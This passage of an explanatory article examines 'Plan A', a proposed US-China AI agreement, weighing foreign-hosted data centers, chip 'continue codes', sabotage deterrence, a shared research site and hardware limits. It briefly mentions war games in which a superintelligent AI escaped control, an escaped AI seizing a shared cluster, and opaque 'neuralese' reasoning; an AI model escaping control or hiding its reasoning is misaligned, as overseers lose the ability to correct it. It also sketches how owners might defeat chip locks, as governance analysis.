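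Trump also urged Americans to accept data centers and make developers pay for permission to build them. According to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026), hostility to data centers was a potent issue in that month's midterm elections, and towns that refuse permits have become a bottleneck for the industry. This opposition could eventually help a plan to build abroad, because a site in a place like the Gobi Desert would not disturb American residents.

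Four days before Trump's announcement, the Commerce Department published new limits on chip exports. A foreign data center that sells a significant amount of computing to Chinese companies must get an American license within 90 days or face limits on future chip supplies (AsiaOne, 2026, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*). Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses too, because the commerce secretary thinks buyers there are more likely than usual to pass chips on (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). American companies running their own data centers in those five countries are exempt.

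The rule's drafters want to prevent arrangements like a Chinese data center in Canada that uses American chips. The rule might allow an American site in Mongolia, which is not one of the five countries, but officials who worry about chips leaking out of Malaysia would be no less worried about a site next to China.

China reportedly plans to spend about $295 billion on data centers at home, whereas Plan A would send most of this kind of investment to Canada. China is also trying to replace American chips. The best one it can buy with a license is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and Chinese companies have ordered few of them, according to the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

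These policies may not last. Plan A envisions a deal in 2029, and Trump's term ends in January of that year. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he was encouraged by how quickly the Trump administration had gone from condemning AI licensing to stopping the release of an Anthropic model. The reversal shows that the US government can change its position on regulating companies, but giving a rival power over American property would be a much bigger change.

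### The talks since September

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*) and on using the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

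They met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterward Trump told NBC that they both favored "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. He said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation meant to control or suppress the technology, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent described a more specific result, an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The two presidents will probably meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

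None of this limits either country's compute or lets inspectors into a data center. The incident channel could still be useful under a later deal, because a government that saw something alarming at an exposed site would have someone to call. The military pledge seems to rule out Davidson's proposal to let AI systems bomb a violator's data centers without human approval. It might not rule out an automatic cutoff of continue codes, which is hard to describe as a military operation.

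Kokotajlo doesn't expect China to want a deal now. He told 80,000 Hours that its leaders probably don't take loss of control over AI very seriously and believe time is on their side. They might reconsider after more frightening incidents, or once they realized American compute would keep the US ahead until superintelligence arrived. He and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%.

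Kokotajlo thinks American export controls have probably made a deal less likely, partly because they led to smuggling. If Chinese officials don't know where the smuggled chips are, they can't prove to Washington that they have declared everything. He would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games. In quite a few of them, the United States and China suddenly agreed to unplug their data centers, usually after a superintelligent AI had escaped control. If a real agreement came about in a similar panic, it could not begin with cross-hosting, because the foreign sites would take years to build. The governments would have to start by switching off or inspecting chips at home, and if that worked, they might see little reason to move the chips abroad later.

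Kokotajlo also now thinks the United States would be more likely to get a deal with China if it regulated its own companies first. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, he regretted that nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal. One rule he suggested to 80,000 Hours would make leading AI companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. They now use perhaps half for each. Congress could pass such a rule without Mongolia's agreement. He guesses that the rule would slow AI progress by 25% to 50%. It would slow China too, because Chinese companies copy so much from American ones.

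### What relocation would cost

Plan A leaves existing chips where they are, so much of the cost would come from building new sites in less convenient places. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, estimate that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt data center more than $500 million. They found that building a major site takes 18 months longer in Germany than in the United States. If building in Mongolia took as long as in Germany, a 100-megawatt site there would lose at least $750 million. A 300-megawatt site, the size of the original Colossus, would lose at least $2.25 billion, nearly a third of what Colossus's hardware cost.

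The biggest American technology companies are spending about $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, so they could afford this. They could also start work on later sites earlier, so that the delay would mostly affect the first ones. Governments that had signed a deal in order to slow AI down might not mind the delay.

Electricity could be a harder limit than money. In the early 2020s, Mongolia's power stations had a total capacity of roughly 1.5 gigawatts, enough to run five sites the size of Colossus if the country's homes and mines got no power. American companies would have to build their own power stations, and they would probably buy much of the equipment and fuel from China or Russia.

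Unequal delays would also make the deterrent one-sided. Suppose China's sites in Canada opened after 24 months and the American sites in Mongolia after 42. For 18 months, the United States could threaten China's new chips while having none of its own at risk. China would presumably refuse to open its sites until the American ones were ready, and American companies would ask to run their new chips at home in the meantime. A government that granted temporary permission might find that permission very hard to withdraw.

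Direct exchange could begin sooner if the host had empty buildings with enough power, because existing servers can be flown in. At Carnegie's rate, having a 100-megawatt site's chips out of use for three months during the move would cost about $125 million. The obstacle would be American law, which currently forbids selling China any chip better than the H200.

### What the hosts could gain or refuse

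Friedman expects host governments to bargain over sovereignty, access to technology, security guarantees and a share of the profits. Kokotajlo agrees that they would bargain, and thinks many countries would like to host data centers because "it would confer geopolitical power to them".

Mongolia has good reasons to be interested. It lies between Russia and China and has long sought other partners, such as the United States and Japan, to avoid depending entirely on its neighbors. Billions of dollars of American investment would reduce that dependence. But the deal would also require Mongolia to let Chinese soldiers cross its border in some circumstances. Its constitution bans foreign troops unless parliament passes a law admitting them, and the last Soviet troops left only in 1992. Mongolian politicians could reasonably worry that Chinese troops would not leave once admitted.

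Canada needs the investment less and would probably face stronger political objections. It banned the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G phone networks in 2022 on security grounds, but would have to accept enormous Chinese data centers. It would also have to let American troops in to seize them, even though Trump has repeatedly suggested that Canada should become an American state. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, said that if she were Canadian she might protest quite a lot.

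Plan A expects hosts to agree partly because they would get jobs. Jobs are a weak inducement in a scenario where only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37. Hosts would do better to ask for a share of the computing or part of the income from it.

If Canada refused, China would have few other choices near the United States, whose only other land neighbor is Mexico. The United States could consider more countries, since China borders 14, but those include North Korea and Afghanistan.

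A host's power over the chips would grow as the agreement went on. By 2040, chips made before the deal would make up well under 0.1% of America's compute. If all the newer chips were in Mongolia, a country of 3.5 million people could cut the electricity and shut down most of the AI that the American economy depended on.

Plan A warns that a company or a president could use AI to take over a country. Cross-hosting might be a useful check on this. American courts and agencies might be unable to stop a president who did this, but a host country such as Mongolia could turn off the machines on its territory. In that sense, cross-hosting would give power over AI to countries that otherwise have none.

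Letting more governments shut down a site would also make a shutdown more likely. Suppose each government had a 3% chance each year of shutting the site down for reasons of its own, such as a dispute over rent. Over ten years, the chance of a shutdown would be 26% with one such government, 46% with two and 78% with five. The United States could divide its chips among several hosts so that no single host could stop everything, but it would then have to bargain with all of them, and China would need to be able to reach every site.

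A small host may also be unable to use its veto freely. If China wanted the American site closed, it could stop buying Mongolian coal and copper until the Mongolian government shut the site on the pretext of a safety problem. The United States would then lose its chips without China sending soldiers or formally breaking the deal. Canada could better resist such pressure from the United States, though it also sells most of its exports to its larger neighbor.

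### Four other safeguards

According to Astral Codex Ten, a deal between the United States and China must benefit each country even if that country expects the other to cheat as much as it can. Other arrangements might meet that test without involving Mongolia or Canada.

| Safeguard | What it protects against | How it could fail | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue codes from the rival | A country racing ahead with its declared chips | The owner bypasses the lock, or the rival abuses it | The two governments and their chipmakers |
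| Chips at home, under threat of sabotage | An open attempt to dominate AI | The attack comes too late or starts a war | Nobody |
| One shared site | Secret research, if all the large research clusters are there | The host takes the site, or the partners cannot agree how to run it | All the partners and the host |
| A limit on new hardware | A very fast intelligence explosion after a deal collapses | Better algorithms reach secret projects | The countries that make chips and chip-making equipment |

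### Continue codes alone

If each country's chips needed codes from the other to run, the chips could stay on home territory. The rival could stop them by withholding the codes but could not capture them, which would remove the temptation to seize them that hosting creates.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes how such a chip might work. The chip would contain many small security blocks, each controlling an essential function such as addition or message passing. Each block would keep a count of permitted operations, starting at zero when the chip is switched on. A valid license would add to the count, each operation would subtract one, and the block would stop working at zero. To use the chip without a license, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits around them.

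The two governments would have to decide how long each license should let the chips run. If it lasted a week, a broken cable would do no harm, but a country that broke the deal could keep its chips running for a week after the licenses stopped coming. By 2040, an intelligence explosion might take less than a day, so each license would have to expire after a few hours. The connection between the two countries would then need to be extremely reliable, even during a quarrel.

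An owner might also save up its allowance. If licenses covered full-time use but the owner ran its chips half the time for a month, it would have about two weeks of full operation in reserve, enough for the two-week explosion that Plan A's figures imply for 2033. The designers could prevent this by capping how much a block can store.

The more serious worry is that chips kept at home would be held by the country with the strongest reason to unlock them, and its engineers could practice on them in private for years. The rival would also have to trust the factory that made them. If Huawei made the Chinese chips, American inspectors would have to confirm that the blocks worked and that no hidden circuit bypassed them.

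The codes may also be too easy to withhold. The rival could stop the chips without sending troops or breaking anything, so it might do so over a tariff. The owner could retaliate by stopping the rival's chips, and that threat would discourage the rival if both depended on AI about equally. As with exposed sites, fear of retaliation might also stop a government from acting when it should.

### Chips at home under threat of sabotage

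Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which countries keep their chips on their own territory and rivals threaten to sabotage them. Rivals could start by secretly degrading a project's training runs and, if that failed, go as far as bombing its data centers.

This safeguard needs nobody's consent, which is a great advantage over Plan A. It also leaves the chips where they are hardest to seize, since China is not going to occupy Northern Virginia, for example. A government that worried only about losing its chips would probably prefer it to cross-hosting.

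Sabotage by hacking would be a difficult way to enforce limits on AI, whether it was secret or obvious. If hackers secretly spoiled a training run, the company might blame faulty chips and start again, without realizing that anyone had punished it. If the hackers made their work obvious, the company would close the security hole they had used, and they would need a new one next time. A government that ran out of such methods would have to attack a nuclear power's homeland or give up on enforcing the limits.

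### One shared site

The partners could instead do all their advanced AI research in a single, jointly run data center. Each would have staff in the building who could see what the machines were doing, so the partners would not need to publish their methods to the world, as they would under Plan A. It would also be easy to notice if someone started a second large research cluster, since there would otherwise be only one.

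A shared site could not hold all the world's chips. The giant sites that Epoch AI surveyed have compute equivalent to 12 million H100s, which is only about a quarter of deployed compute. Even that much would need about 18 gigawatts at Colossus's 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The shared site would therefore have to be for research, while data centers elsewhere ran finished models for customers. Inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody used those data centers for secret research.

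The partners would also have to agree on what to run. If the United States wanted to train a stronger model and China wanted to wait, they could not both do what they wanted. Either the partners would vote, which a great power might not accept, or each would have a veto and whichever wanted to move slowest would set the pace, which some people would welcome.

The site would also be a tempting target. Whoever governed the land could seize everything at once, and an enemy of all the partners could destroy it in one raid. An AI that escaped control there would have the world's largest research cluster, with no comparable one elsewhere to use against it. Researchers could also go home knowing the best ideas.

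A smaller version avoids most of these problems. Harack and colleagues propose a data center, verified by both sides, that only checks work done elsewhere. It would run privacy-preserving computations, which can confirm a fact about secret data without revealing the data. The site would not need many chips, so a host that seized it would gain little. But it would not stop violations, so the partners would still need a way to punish any it detected.

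### Fewer chips and better software

In his critique for Forethought, Davidson would rather ban new data centers and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If the deal then collapsed, there would be no new chips to make an intelligence explosion 25 or 600 times faster, nor would dozens of companies have acquired enough compute to start one.

Davidson admits two large drawbacks, the first of which concerns safety. A company with plenty of compute can make its models more capable by making them bigger, while they still reason in words that people can check. A company without it may turn to models that reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people cannot read. He answers that researchers will eventually have to learn to make such models safe, and that weaker AI they already trust could help.

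The other drawback is that algorithms leak to secret projects. Davidson suggests better security, and algorithms that work only on very large clusters or on special chips that a secret project would not have. But limiting hardware also makes hidden chips more important. Scott Alexander estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips. If nobody built any more, the declared projects would always have about 66 times as much compute as a secret project that gathered all the missing chips. If compute grew a hundredfold and the secret project got none of the new chips, the declared projects would have about 6,600 times as much. Growth in compute therefore makes it much harder to cheat successfully while the deal lasts, although it is also what makes the collapse of Plan A so dangerous.

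Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but he would start by limiting hardware because that is easier to reverse. Governments could allow more chips later, though building them would take time. If they instead allowed a hundredfold increase, they would find it very hard to make people destroy the extra chips.

Kokotajlo would still rather limit algorithms, but he told 80,000 Hours that this was "a very reasonable alternative plan" and accepted that governments might be too frightened of the economic damage to destroy the chips. He and Davidson therefore disagree mainly about whether the threat of destruction would work. If it would, governments could safely let compute grow; otherwise, Davidson's plan looks better.

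China might see it differently from both of them. Forethought's critique estimates that a freeze on new hardware would preserve an American lead of about ten to one, while Plan A would shrink it to less than two to one by 2040. The critique counts this against Plan A, warning that if the deal collapsed, China would have caught up in algorithms and probably in chip technology, and might use its industrial strength to dominate the world under a single dictator. Davidson would prefer a version of the plan that kept the balance closer to today's.

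But China would be signing the deal to escape the balance that appeals to the United States. The United States could offer a compromise, such as letting China build a limited number of new data centers while American companies built none, but an American president would have a hard time defending that to Congress.

### Why combine codes with foreign sites

Combining continue codes with foreign sites reassures people who distrust one method or the other. It also helps because the two methods fail for different reasons. If an engineer found a flaw in the chips and defeated the codes, troops could still enter the building. Codes could still be withheld if a snowstorm or an air defense battery stopped the troops.

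Suppose each method had a 20% chance of failing when a government needed it. If the failures were unrelated, both would fail only 4% of the time. The chance of both failing would actually be higher, because a country planning to break the deal would prepare to defeat both.

The methods can also support each other. In the design described in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power. If an American company in Mongolia had secretly saved up two weeks of allowance, China could stop sending codes and ask the Mongolian government to cut the electricity for a minute. When the power came back, the chips would have no allowance left to run on. China could not do the same to a site in Virginia, where no neighboring government could cut the power.

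Combining codes with hosting abroad would let more people stop the chips by mistake or out of spite, and the deal would need the consent of hosts as well as chipmakers. If no suitable host agreed, negotiators could still use the codes and leave the chips at home. They would then rely on a lock that the owner could study in private for as long as the deal lasted.
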